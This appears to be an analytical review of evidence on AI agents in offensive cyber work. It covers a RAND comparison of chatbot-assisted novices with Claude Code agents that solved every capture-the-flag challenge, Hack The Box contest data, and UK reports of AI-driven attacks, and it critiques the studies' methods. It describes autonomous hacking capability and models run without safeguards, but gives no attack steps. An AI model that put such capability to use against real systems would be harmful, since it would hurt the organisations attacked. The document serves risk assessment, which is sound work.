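Most benchmarks run the agent alone, although in practice somebody chooses the target, reads the output and steps in when the agent gets stuck. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compare people who used chatbots with agents that worked largely by themselves. In an earlier study by their US research institute, RAND, participants had up to eight hours for capture-the-flag challenges and could use the best chatbots of August 2025. Most still struggled, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges.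 The AI's help made no statistically significant difference.

The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, with instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person had to intervene only when a program hung.

This is good evidence that the challenges no longer require expertise. It is less direct evidence about novices, because none took part in the second test, where the researchers ran the agents themselves. Someone without their experience might not notice that a program had hung, or might give up during installation. The second test also used newer models than the first study, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of letting it act on its own.

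One agent also used changes that another model had already made to the target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues rightly present this as a risk for organisations that clean up incompletely after an attack, but it is also a flaw in the test, because the earlier changes made the agent's task easier. Resetting the target before each run would have prevented this. The researchers recommend including active defenders in future evaluations, which would cost more and make the score depend on how good those defenders are.

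Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports on a 2025 contest in which teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69, although the AI-assisted teams there were three to four times faster. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

Hack The Box takes the shrinking advantage as a sign that AI adds less to what experts can already do, but there are other explanations. Nothing indicates that the organisers assigned teams to the two groups at random, and a team that sets up an AI agent for a contest is probably more committed than one that registers out of curiosity. If the human-only group contained more casual entrants, part of the 3.2 would be due to them rather than to AI. Limiting the comparison to the top 5% removes many casual entrants, which would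 shrink the advantage. The limited number of challenges could also shrink it, because when one team solves nearly all of them, another cannot do much better.

The company's 2026 competition has the same problem. Agent accounts appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams (68%) but only 16 of the next 75 (21%). Using agents may have helped teams place higher, but stronger teams may also have been more likely to adopt them, and Hack The Box warns against treating the association as a cause. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, but AI probably contributed to more, since a person who solved a challenge with a chatbot's help could have submitted the flag from an ordinary account. A fair test would randomly assign teams of similar ability to work with or without AI, and would include forensic cases as well as flags.

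### Attacks outside the laboratory

Reports from real organisations offer a separate check on what the attack scores imply. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in early November 2026 that companies were finding and repairing flaws at record speed, with more than a thousand fixes to the Linux kernel in one month, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Finding flaws is usually counted as an offensive skill, but defenders seemed to be benefiting more from it at that point.

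Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) describes attacks that had little in common with Zero Energy. The attackers combined freely available attack software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and exploited known weaknesses. AI made them faster and more persistent and lowered their costs, but gave them no abilities that a typical attacker would lack without it.

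That fits the attack scores better than it may seem, because AISI tested the strongest models with their safeguards off, and most criminals can't get those. They can get open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's controls. In 2025, AISI's tests found that such models were six to ten months behind the best ones, and AISI later found that the gap had narrowed. It cautions that open models may not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If they do repeat it, organisations may have months, rather than years, before ordinary attackers can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did in Zero Energy.
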